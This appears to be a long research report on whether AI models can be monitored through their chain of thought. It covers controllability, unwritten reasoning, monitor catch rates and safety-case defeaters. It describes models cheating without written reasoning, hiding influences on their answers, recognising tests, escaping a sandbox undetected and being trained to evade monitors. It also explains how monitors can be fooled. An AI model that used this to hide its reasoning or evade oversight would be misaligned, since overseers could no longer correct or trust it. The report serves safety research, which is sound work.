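One early sign of decline turned out to be noise. In a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the monitoring score fell late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to how they had selected cases. They had estimated each hint's effect from 30 samples with the hint and 30 without, and kept every case in which the estimate was above zero. But when a hint has no effect, roughly half of such estimates are positive by chance. Late in the run the model had mostly stopped responding to the hints, so the researchers were measuring how often the monitor detected behavior that wasn't there. They now use some of the samples to select cases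 and the rest to compute the score. This leaves too few valid cases to report a score from about step 600 onward.

### Control over the written reasoning

If a model can control what its reasoning shows, the reasoning is less trustworthy even when the monitor reads it correctly. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers measured this ability by giving models more than 13,000 problems, each with a harmless instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. CoT controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow their instructions.

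The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many models noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. One small open model's compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly.

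OpenAI took the low scores as good news but could not explain them, which made it hard to say how long they would last. Nishimura-Gasparian then trained four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. On OpenAI's test, which used mostly different instructions, their average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but so little training probably brought out an ability the models already had. Ordinary training might do the same by accident. Nishimura-Gasparian points to a rise from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. The experiment did not test whether the four models also became harder to monitor.

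### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

By May 2026 researchers were expecting a decline. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, academia and nonprofits to assess how oversight would change. Taylor, the lead author, added a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" because models that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught, but that researchers might still be playing on "easy mode".

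Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. OpenAI used the evaluation suite from December 2025, with some additions, and did not encourage the model to evade the monitor in these tests. Astra had a lower average score than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra than with Sol, while one that read only actions did better.

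Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length from the two models, the difference largely disappeared among the longer ones in several environments. When it instead ran both models at medium reasoning effort, the difference was especially large, because Astra wrote far less at that setting. The equal-length comparison helps explain the decline, but the equal-effort comparison is closer to what a company faces after an upgrade, when nothing holds length constant.

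In two environments, Astra was still harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. One uses health questions to test whether a patient's opinion influences the model's answers. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. The other tests destructive actions, which are the coding company's main worry, although OpenAI expects monitors to recognize the most destructive ones from the actions alone.

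The improvement in action-only monitoring is harder to interpret. Some of it was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one environment, Sol's lower score came mostly from two cases the monitor missed.

Astra's control over its reasoning increased much more sharply. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that length GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of its texts and Sol in 16.1%, while Astra did so in 60.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with the March scores, which OpenAI had not adjusted for length, but the difference between the three models is too large for length to explain.

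OpenAI has not found the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it. It had accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models during training and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to the small open model in the March study. If the open model learned to reason for longer as it trained, that may explain part of the difference, but it would not explain why Astra's controllability rose.

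OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. If it can't, the argument from necessity still works for tasks that Astra cannot do without writing out its reasoning. But the argument covers fewer tasks than before, because Astra can now do much more without writing out its reasoning.

### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers express no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the hardest tasks a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The person's time is only a measure of difficulty, since the model answers almost at once.

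AISI's tests with mathematics problems suggest a large jump. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's December findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with an estimated 6 minutes for the best earlier model. When Astra was released, OpenAI described AISI's results as a possible increase of about an order of magnitude, which is roughly consistent with the later figures.

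*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* checks the increase with a wider set of 37 benchmarks that includes puzzles, science questions and coding. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate had been 3 minutes. Astra was difficult to measure because it got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would begin to fail. The estimate then depends heavily on how the researchers deal with this gap:

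| Method, using the benchmarks with short answers | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume that Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |
| Remove the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly vary | 9 minutes |

The researchers estimated Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected to the imaginary benchmarks, because Astra might well solve half of the real tasks that take people two to four hours. In that reader's view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and the data show only that it would probably be above 8 minutes. Either way, the increase over GPT-5.5 is probably real, and much faster than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

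A single overall horizon obscures how much Astra's horizon varied between benchmarks, from 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours on a task that involved judging another AI's behavior. With the ten imaginary benchmarks included, its horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was only about a minute and a half. A harmful plan with several steps that must all work may therefore be too hard for Astra even if it can often do each step alone.

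Readers of the estimate also disagreed about what it means for safety. One argued that a few minutes of unwritten planning is enough for a model to form a harmful intention, and that the model can repeat such planning many times in a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too short for real long-term planning against good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning.

### Why better prediction makes reasoning harder to read

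In November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, an OpenAI study, looked for the causes of both trends. They found that no-CoT capability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

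perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One plausible reason for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is that people often write down a result without the steps that led to it, so a model has to work out the steps internally to predict the result.

The link matters because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. A developer can choose not to grade a model's reasoning, or avoid architectures that reason without text, but it can hardly stop training models to predict text better. If the link holds, each better base model will need to write less reasoning for the same task, even if nobody intends that.

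Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability. The reinforcement learning finding is more consistent with Astra than with the March study, and suggests that the March result does not generalize to all training. The researchers call no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but take the two together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

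### Catch rates and proxies

A proxy measures something that should affect the catch rate, not the catch rate itself. A horizon of 40 minutes shows that a model could do more without leaving written evidence, and a controllability score of 60.9% shows that it can often shape its reasoning when asked. A company cannot put either number into the expected-harm formula, because neither gives the share of harmful attempts that a monitor would miss.

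Direct catch rates are less common, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes some because its benchmarks contain tasks in which the tested model acts as the monitor. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, Astra caught 99% of the harmful cases in one set when it could read another agent's reasoning and actions, and 54% when it could read only the actions. GPT-5.5 caught 99% and 56% of the same cases, so access to the reasoning mattered far more than which of the two models did the monitoring.

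These figures allow a rough estimate of how much missing reasoning might lower a monitor's catch rate. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful attempts that come with informative reasoning and 54% of those that don't. If one attempt in five lacks informative reasoning, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90%, the same as in the running example. If half of the attempts lack it, the catch rate falls to about 77%. The calculation assumes that attempts with and without informative reasoning are otherwise equally easy to detect, which may not be true, but it shows that a monitor can become much less useful even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

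In AISI's December tests, researchers also told Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox. Of the attempts it carried out, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor could read actions but not reasoning, so this is not a miss rate for chain-of-thought monitoring. 凤凰网科技 notes that the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

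The 45% figure counts only attempts that both succeeded and went undetected, so it is not the monitor's miss rate, even among attempts. A less capable model's failed escapes don't add to the figure, even if the monitor missed them. The increase from 15% to 45% may therefore reflect better skill at escaping as well as worse detection. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

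Published reports often do not let readers separate four quantities: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often a monitor detects misbehavior, and how much the chain of thought adds to that detection. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to report all four, but its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them does. The detection rate and the chain of thought's contribution to it are the most useful for a safety case because they describe the monitor's performance. Naturalness and faithfulness help explain why that performance changed.

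### From instructed tests to ordinary use

Tests that instruct a model to control or omit its reasoning measure whether it can do so, but not how often it would do so unprompted. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but it limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures for ordinary use. Even with instructions, the models had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

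Tests that instruct a model to control its reasoning may not measure the worst case. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that a model might have this ability but not show it when a prompt asks for it. The low scores of early 2026 therefore did not prove that the models lacked the ability. High scores are more informative, because a model that follows the instruction 60.9% of the time has the ability, whether or not it uses it in other settings.

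The decline in Astra's average monitorability appeared in tests without any instruction to evade monitoring, so it can't be only a product of adversarial testing. AISI also looked for cheating, which means pursuing a task by unintended or unauthorized means. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in its chain of thought. This could happen without any attempt at concealment if a shortcut is easy enough to take without written reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would then find nothing to flag.

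The evidence closest to everyday work comes from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. The company's monitor flagged 73 serious actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by Astra, a reduction of 53%. OpenAI cites results like these as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the monitor would also raise fewer flags if it missed more of Astra's serious actions. Leaving false alarms aside, if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor's catch rate would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol to explain the whole reduction. A difference that large seems unlikely, especially since Astra's actions have become easier to monitor. A smaller drop in the catch rate could still explain part of the reduction.

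Even uninstructed tests differ from ordinary use if the model recognizes them. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found signs of such awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks, up from 2.8% for Sol. When it removed the tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check depends on the chain of thought, so it can't remove tasks in which a model recognized the test without writing that it had.

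### What the evidence supports

Reading a model's reasoning has so far kept its advantage over reading its actions alone. OpenAI found this advantage in almost every setting it tested in 2025, and it was still substantial on average in the September 2026 tests that included Astra. Monitors still need to see actions, however. In OpenAI's tests of deliberate sabotage by Astra, monitors that could read actions detected much more than those that could read only the chain of thought.

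The evidence of decline is also fairly strong, because it comes from more than one developer and from different kinds of test. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a decline in the institute's own pre-release tests, and Taylor and colleagues say parts of it came faster than they expected. How much the decline affects catch rates in ordinary use is much less certain, because the largest changes are in proxies and in tests with explicit instructions.

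AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. For the coding agent, a monitor's record is therefore most credible for harms that need extended planning. It is less credible for harmful actions simple enough to take without writing out any reasoning first, unless the action itself reveals the misbehavior.

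## What argument can rest on reading the chain of thought, and what would defeat it?

Monitoring a chain of thought works best against harms that a model cannot plan without writing. In October 2025 Julian Schulz, of Meridian Research in Cambridge, built a safety argument on this idea. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* gives it two parts, which for a single kind of catastrophe come to this:

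- Inability premise: without its chain of thought, the model cannot cause the catastrophe.
- Detection premise: if the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to cause the catastrophe, a monitor detects that reasoning.
- Conclusion: the model cannot cause the catastrophe without the monitor detecting it.

If the model can't cause the catastrophe without reasoning in its chain of thought, and the monitor would detect that reasoning, then the model can't cause the catastrophe undetected. To show that detection would prevent the catastrophe, the developer must also show that the monitor would be running and that someone would stop the model in time.

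Schulz uses the example of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself off its developer's servers. A safety case for that danger doesn't cover any others, and any route to catastrophe that needs no readable reasoning requires a separate case. The coding company's agent, for example, can delete a production database with one short command. The inability premise is therefore false for that harm, and the company has to rely on its backup and on a monitor that checks the agent's actions. The premise is much more plausible for a flaw that an agent plants in the code so carefully that it survives weeks of review.

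### What the argument does not require

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Researchers have found many cases in which it doesn't, including answers that depend on considerations the model never mentions and written reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact. Schulz accepts these findings and agrees that nobody can take the text as ground truth about what happens inside a model.

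The argument still holds because Schulz, drawing on work by Emmons and others, distinguishes text that a model needs to reach its result from text that only rationalizes a result it could have reached anyway. Suppose the coding agent picks a software library because the engineer seems to like it, but writes that the library is faster. This explanation is unfaithful, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because the agent didn't need the text and the choice is harmless. If the agent has to coordinate changes across forty files and can't do so without notes, the notes contain the reasoning it used. Emmons and colleagues found that the models of 2025 reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text. Schulz therefore allows a model to write irrelevant reasoning, and to reason without writing on harmless tasks, as long as tests show that it can't cause the catastrophe through unwritten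 reasoning alone.

This affects how to interpret the monitorability scores. A patient's opinion swayed GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions without appearing in its reasoning. That reasoning was unfaithful, but Astra probably didn't need written reasoning for the task, so the result doesn't refute either premise. A high score is equally weak evidence for the premises if nothing in the test required dangerous reasoning.

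The detection premise allows no exceptions, so a monitor with a 90% catch rate doesn't satisfy it. A developer with such a monitor can claim only that it detects nine in ten attempts that depend on written reasoning. This weaker claim supplies a miss rate for the expected-harm formula, but only for harm from those attempts. The monitor has more chances to catch a long plan, unless it consistently misses that kind of plan.

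### Testing what a model can do without writing

To test the inability premise, evaluators run the usual tests for a dangerous capability but prevent the model from reasoning in text. Schulz describes two ways to get this wrong.

Evaluators will overestimate what a model can do without written reasoning if it still writes its reasoning somewhere else. Switching off the designated reasoning section is not enough, because the model can work through intermediate steps in its reply. Schulz suggests allowing only very short replies, multiple-choice answers or code without comments. For an agent, the restriction would have to cover any text it can write and later read back. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, because it may lead the developer to abandon a sound argument but not to rely on a false one.

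Underestimating what a model can do without written reasoning is the more dangerous error. Even meaningless filler text can help a model by giving it room for more computation, so Schulz would allow filler during the test and train a copy of the model to use it as well as possible. A model may also deliberately underperform, which evaluators can counter by training a copy on correct answers with the reasoning removed. If the copy still can't learn the task, the task probably requires written reasoning. Schulz expects that current models cannot hide an ability from this kind of training, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

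The tests have to use the dangerous task or something close to it. An overall time horizon for unwritten reasoning, such as the 15 to 40 minutes that researchers consider most likely for Astra, is a good reason to repeat old tests, but it doesn't show whether Astra could plan a flaw that code review would miss.

### Testing whether the monitor would notice

The detection premise depends on the model as much as the monitor. A developer can use examples of dangerous reasoning to show that the monitor recognizes it when it is written in plain language. The developer also has to show that the model can't do the same reasoning in a form the monitor would miss.

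To test whether a model can evade a monitor, Schulz recommends the method of Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help with evasion and recorded how well each kind worked. With enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, the models evaded it completely. A developer can therefore claim only that evasion would take more help than the model has had, not that it is impossible.

How much help the tests should give the model depends on the kind of safety case. For a control argument, Schulz would include everything a prompt could supply, because a widely deployed model will probably come across published research on the subject. The requirement is looser if developers use the monitor only during red-teaming before release, since they control what the model reads. Training is harder to deal with because developers would have to compare the pressure that produced evasion in the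 test with the pressure in the model's real training, and Schulz calls a rigorous comparison an open problem.

A model might also fail these tests on purpose. Schulz proposes to detect this by measuring how fast the model learns to encode its reasoning in one subject and then in a second. A model new to the skill should take longer in the first subject, so one that learns equally fast in both probably had the skill already. Nobody had tried this for encoded reasoning when Schulz proposed it.

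Encoded reasoning can take three forms. The model's language may drift until people can no longer read it, the model may reason with concepts that people can't follow even when they are spelled out, or ordinary-looking text may carry a hidden meaning. The first two at least look odd, so a developer can have the monitor flag any text it can't interpret. Text with a hidden meaning looks normal, so the evidence against it has to come from tests of the model's abilities rather than from reading more of the text.

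*Monitoring Monitorability* gives some evidence that tests can find such problems. OpenAI's evaluations detected simple models that researchers had deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. Detecting these positive controls shows that the evaluations work on an obvious case, but the evaluations might still miss subtle ones.

When developers fix the problems a monitor finds, the problems it can't detect remain. Schulz warns that this selects for misbehavior that evades monitoring, even if nobody trains the model against the monitor. A catch rate measured before several rounds of fixes may therefore overstate how much of the remaining misbehavior the monitor can catch.

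### Three ways to defeat an argument

A defeater can contradict a claim, break the inference that leads to it, or discredit the evidence. Suppose the coding company claims that its monitor detects any plan to plant a flaw, because it detected all 50 such plans in a test. The claim is false if an engineer later finds a planted flaw and the monitor had read the plan without raising an alarm. The inference fails if all 50 plans came from an older model, because the test report may be accurate and still reveal little about the current model. The evidence is wrong if whoever scored the test counted alarms that came after the flaw was already in the code.

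A rebutting defeater denies a claim. Many writers use "undercutting" for a broken inference and "undermining" for discredited evidence, but usage varies. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for safety arguments about fast-changing systems, uses "undercutting" for any evidence that fails to justify its claim, because it is either insufficient or irrelevant. If a rebutting defeater holds up, the company has to change the system or withdraw the claim. If the inference or evidence is faulty, the claim may still be true, and a better test could restore support for it.

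### Arguing by elimination

In the 2010s Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, a method built around defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim. In this method, confidence grows as defeaters are ruled out, whereas the usual view is that it grows with each success. Someone who wants to rely on a smoke detector could press the test button every day for a year, or they could list the reasons it might fail to wake anyone in a fire, such as a dead battery, a sensor blocked by dust or a bedroom too far down the hall, and rule them out one at a time. The daily tests would repeatedly rule out a dead battery, but they wouldn't show whether the alarm would wake someone in a distant bedroom.

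Each answer to a doubt may raise further doubts. If a company uses a list of its servers to rule out unmonitored use, someone can ask who keeps the list up to date. The engineers continue until they reach evidence that nobody sees a reason to question, or until they have to leave a doubt unresolved.

They can then report a Baconian score, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, who recommended learning by ruling out rival explanations. If engineers know of seven defeaters and have resolved three, the score is 3 of 7, written 3|7. The score is a count of resolved defeaters, not a 43% probability that the claim is true, and it depends on how people divide the defeaters up. If the engineers split one unresolved defeater about testing into four, the score drops to 3|10, although nothing about the monitor has changed. A trivial defeater also counts as much as a fatal one. A claim that scores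 0|7 may still be true, because the score means only that nobody has resolved a defeater yet. Even at 7|7, someone may later think of an eighth.

The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must also add up to one, whereas their Baconian scores can both be zero if nobody has examined either. The score is useful as a record of work done and work remaining. It takes a different method to decide how much each doubt matters and how confident to be overall.

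### How Assurance 2.0 finds doubts and deals with them

To make doubts easier to find, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that each step should be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them has to be true. In many safety cases the sub-claims only suggest the conclusion, and doubts about the step can go unnoticed. Engineers fix this by adding a side claim that states what else has to hold. In the two-part argument, the step from detection to prevention needs at least two side claims, that the monitor runs wherever the model runs and that someone acts on its alarms before the harm occurs. Once these are written down, both need evidence and anyone can challenge them. If the engineers can't fill a gap yet, Bloomfield and Rushby would have them insert a placeholder side claim stating that something is missing, so that nobody forgets it.

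They also ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight of evidence = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The weight is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way, and negative when the evidence is more likely if the claim is false.

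A safety argument might claim that a model cannot plan a hidden flaw without writing out its reasoning, and cite as evidence that the model failed a test of this ability. A model without the ability is certain to fail. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the evidence has a weight of 0.95/1.05, or 0.90. If it would deliberately fail half of all tests, the weight falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and if it would always deliberately fail, the weight is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend assigning numbers. They find that judging the probabilities as low, medium or high is enough to identify weak evidence.

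Their example is a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed. Engineers had checked the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed, that check is no evidence about the parts that changed. A monitor that a company tested on an earlier model has much the same problem when a new model arrives.

When engineers find a potential defeater, they can show by closer analysis that it isn't one, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. A doubt that remains is a residual doubt, which somebody has examined and consciously accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible if its engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. A case can meet this standard with known doubts, but not with doubts nobody has considered. This is a demanding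 standard for chain-of-thought monitoring at present. AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, so developers are unlikely to have thought of every serious doubt already.

People who build a safety case generally want it to succeed, and tend to notice what supports it. To correct for this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

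Something similar is starting to happen at AI companies. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies and try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a first attempt, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, which is close to the detection premise. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how thorough the evaluation could be.

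### Seven defeaters and the evidence behind them

Some of the main things that could defeat the two-part argument result from models' growing ability to reason without writing and to control what they write. Others are problems with the tests, the records and the people who respond to alarms.

A monitor's test results can depend heavily on how developers generate the artificial attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed 0.2% of successful attacks under one method and 23% under another, which makes the expected harm in the formula 115 times as high. AISI calls it an unsolved problem to show that artificial attacks represent the harmful activity that would occur in deployment. The coding company's 10% miss rate therefore partly reflects its test writers' choices, and another team might have measured 1% or 20%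 with the same monitor.

Models may also recognize a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it, so ordinary test results would make the models look safer than they are. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter this, because some of the awareness never appears in the chain of thought. Test awareness could undermine both premises, since a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do without written reasoning and might also reason more openly than it would in real use.

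A monitor relies on records that an agent with enough access might alter. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) considers current systems relatively bad at concealment, because in recent incidents they left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in logs. Rein still advises companies to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and to protect the systems that record and display it as they would other security-critical equipment.

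Finally, somebody has to act on the alarm. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes this as the job of human reviewers. An OpenAI incident report that Rein links to shows how long this can take. An agent had reached an outside chatbot, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The monitor worked well, but 2.5 hours would have been plenty of time for an agent to finish doing something irreversible.

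| Defeater | What it attacks | Evidence that would answer it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can do more without writing | Denies the inability premise | The model fails at the dangerous task without written reasoning, after serious efforts to bring out the ability | Open and growing; already decisive for harms that take one short action |
| Unreadable or coded reasoning | Denies the detection premise | The model fails to evade the monitor even with help, and unreadable text raises an alarm | Partly answered; OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, but Astra has far more control over its reasoning than earlier models |
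| Unmonitored deployments | Breaks the step from "detectable" to "detected" | A complete list of places where the model runs, checked against the monitor's logs | Open; it has already contributed to a serious incident, but companies can fix it |
| Unrepresentative tests | Breaks the step from test results to the detection premise | Separate teams generate attacks in different ways and find similar miss rates | Open; AISI considers it unsolved |
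| Models that recognize tests | Discredits the evidence for both premises | Tests that examine the model's internals, and results that agree with behavior in real use | Open and growing |
| Altered records | Discredits what the monitor reads | Records that the agent cannot change, and a security team that has tried to change them | Open; current models conceal poorly, according to Rein |
| Alarms that nobody acts on | Breaks the step from detection to prevention | Drills and logs that show the time from alarm to shutdown | Open; depends on the company and the speed of the harm |

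Across the industry the Baconian score is 0|7, because none of these doubts is fully resolved. The coding company might raise its own score to 3|7 within a month or two by listing every place where its agent runs, keeping the logs where the agent can't reach them and holding a few drills. Unrepresentative tests and models that recognize tests are research problems that one company can't solve just by being diligent.

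### What the table leaves out

monika_j and Hobbhahn's work at Apollo proposes six claims about monitors, which provide a check on the list of defeaters. The coverage claim corresponds to the row on unmonitored deployments, and the capability claim, that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, is a version of the detection premise. The claim that the monitors can be trusted has no counterpart in the table. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so whatever is wrong with an agent may also be wrong with the monitor that reviews it. This shared flaw is an eighth defeater, and it discredits the monitor's reports.

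A developer could respond by having people read some of the transcripts the monitor passed, or by adding a monitor based on an older model that the developer has better reason to trust. The older model might not understand everything the newer one writes. Schulz notes that if only a highly capable AI can follow the reasoning, the developer ends up with a deference argument.

monika_j and Hobbhahn also ask whether the developer would appropriately disclose an incident. Disclosure won't stop the incident itself, but outside reviewers depend on it for the best rebutting evidence there is, a real attempt that the monitor missed. They deliberately leave aside sandboxes and the blocking of actions, so a developer who met all their claims would still have to show that detection leads to prevention.

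The table also has no row for training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks developers to show that training did not reward subversion. A record of training can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss, such as the developer accidentally grading the model's reasoning.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that many defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." From a review of 46 papers, it derives 16 criteria for how engineers should document these doubts and turns them into a one-page form. The form records which claim is in doubt, who raised the doubt and how, what it assumes, how severe it is, where and when it applies, what has been done about it and what risk remains. It also records the doubt's status, such as open, mitigated or residual, and the events that should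 prompt another look.

One of the sample cards concerns small drones that fly out of the operator's sight. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors made detection of other aircraft more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors, and that evasive maneuvers came late in two of eight test flights. It also includes a proposed fix that isn't available on every type of drone, and the doubt remains unresolved.

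By these criteria the table above is thin. It doesn't name a particular harm or model version, and it contains no triggers for another look. Here is how the coding company might fill in a shortened card for the first row:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | Without written reasoning, the agent cannot plant a flaw that survives code review |
| Source | Published estimates for new models; the company's own tests have not shown the ability |
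| Assumption | Planning such a flaw would take a skilled person several days |
| Severity | High, because a monitor that reads reasoning might find nothing to flag |
| Triggers | A new model version, or a new estimate of what models can do without writing |
| Response | Repeat the tests for each version; require a second human reviewer for security-critical code |
| Remaining risk | Both reviewers may miss the flaw, and the tests may underestimate the agent |
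| Status | Open |

Much of the argument depends on the entry under "Assumption." If a skilled person could plan the flaw in only half an hour, the claim is already doubtful for a model like Astra, and nothing in the larger table would have given anyone a reason to check.

Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two main case studies and left broader studies with users for later, so it isn't clear how much the cards would improve a real review. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people choose which doubts to record so that a case looks robust. Baconian scores are vulnerable to this, because a developer who added ten trivial doubts to the seven in the table and resolved only those ten would go from 0|7 to 10|17 without making anything safer.

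### Which premise is weaker now

The inability premise is now the weaker one. It is false for harms that take a single short action, and it is becoming less likely to hold for harms that take planning, because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Better text prediction will probably continue this trend. A better monitor of the reasoning can't fix the premise, so the developer can only repeat the tests and restrict the claim to harms that take more planning.

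There are reasons to worry more about the detection premise than the inability premise. The evidence for it is poor, as the range from 0.2% to 23% shows. It could also fail without anyone noticing, whereas a good capability test would reveal a failure of the inability premise in advance. In two of OpenAI's environments, Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor even when both wrote the same amount.

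But most of the decline in Astra's monitorability came from shorter reasoning, which is consistent with Astra needing written reasoning less often and so bears on the inability premise. When a task requires written reasoning, OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can disguise it. So the detection premise may well be true for such tasks, though it lacks good support. For some harms, there is already direct evidence against the inability premise.

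The coding company can still use the argument for a flaw that would take days to plan, if it has tested the agent's current version on that kind of task. When a new version arrives, the company should test whether that version can plan the flaw without writing before retesting the monitor. If it can, a high catch rate on written plans no longer supports the claim, and the company must rely instead on code review and on monitoring the agent's actions.

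## How can confidence in a safety argument be put into numbers?

Someone might be 95% confident that a monitor misses at most 1% of harmful attempts. The 95% measures how strongly the evidence supports the 1% limit, so more tests could raise it to 99% even if the monitor's miss rate stays the same.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the probability stated in a safety claim and the confidence in that claim to a weather forecast and the forecaster's record. If a forecaster who predicts sun has been right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next prediction of sun. A developer can often gain confidence in a claim by allowing for more risk in it. It is hard to be confident that a model poses no risk, but easier to be confident that the chance of a large loss is below a stated figure.

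Sometimes the confidence comes directly from test statistics, as with the 3/n rule for a record with no failures. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that any doubt about the assumptions behind such a figure lowers the confidence, and that engineers usually have to judge by how much.

### What a confident claim is worth

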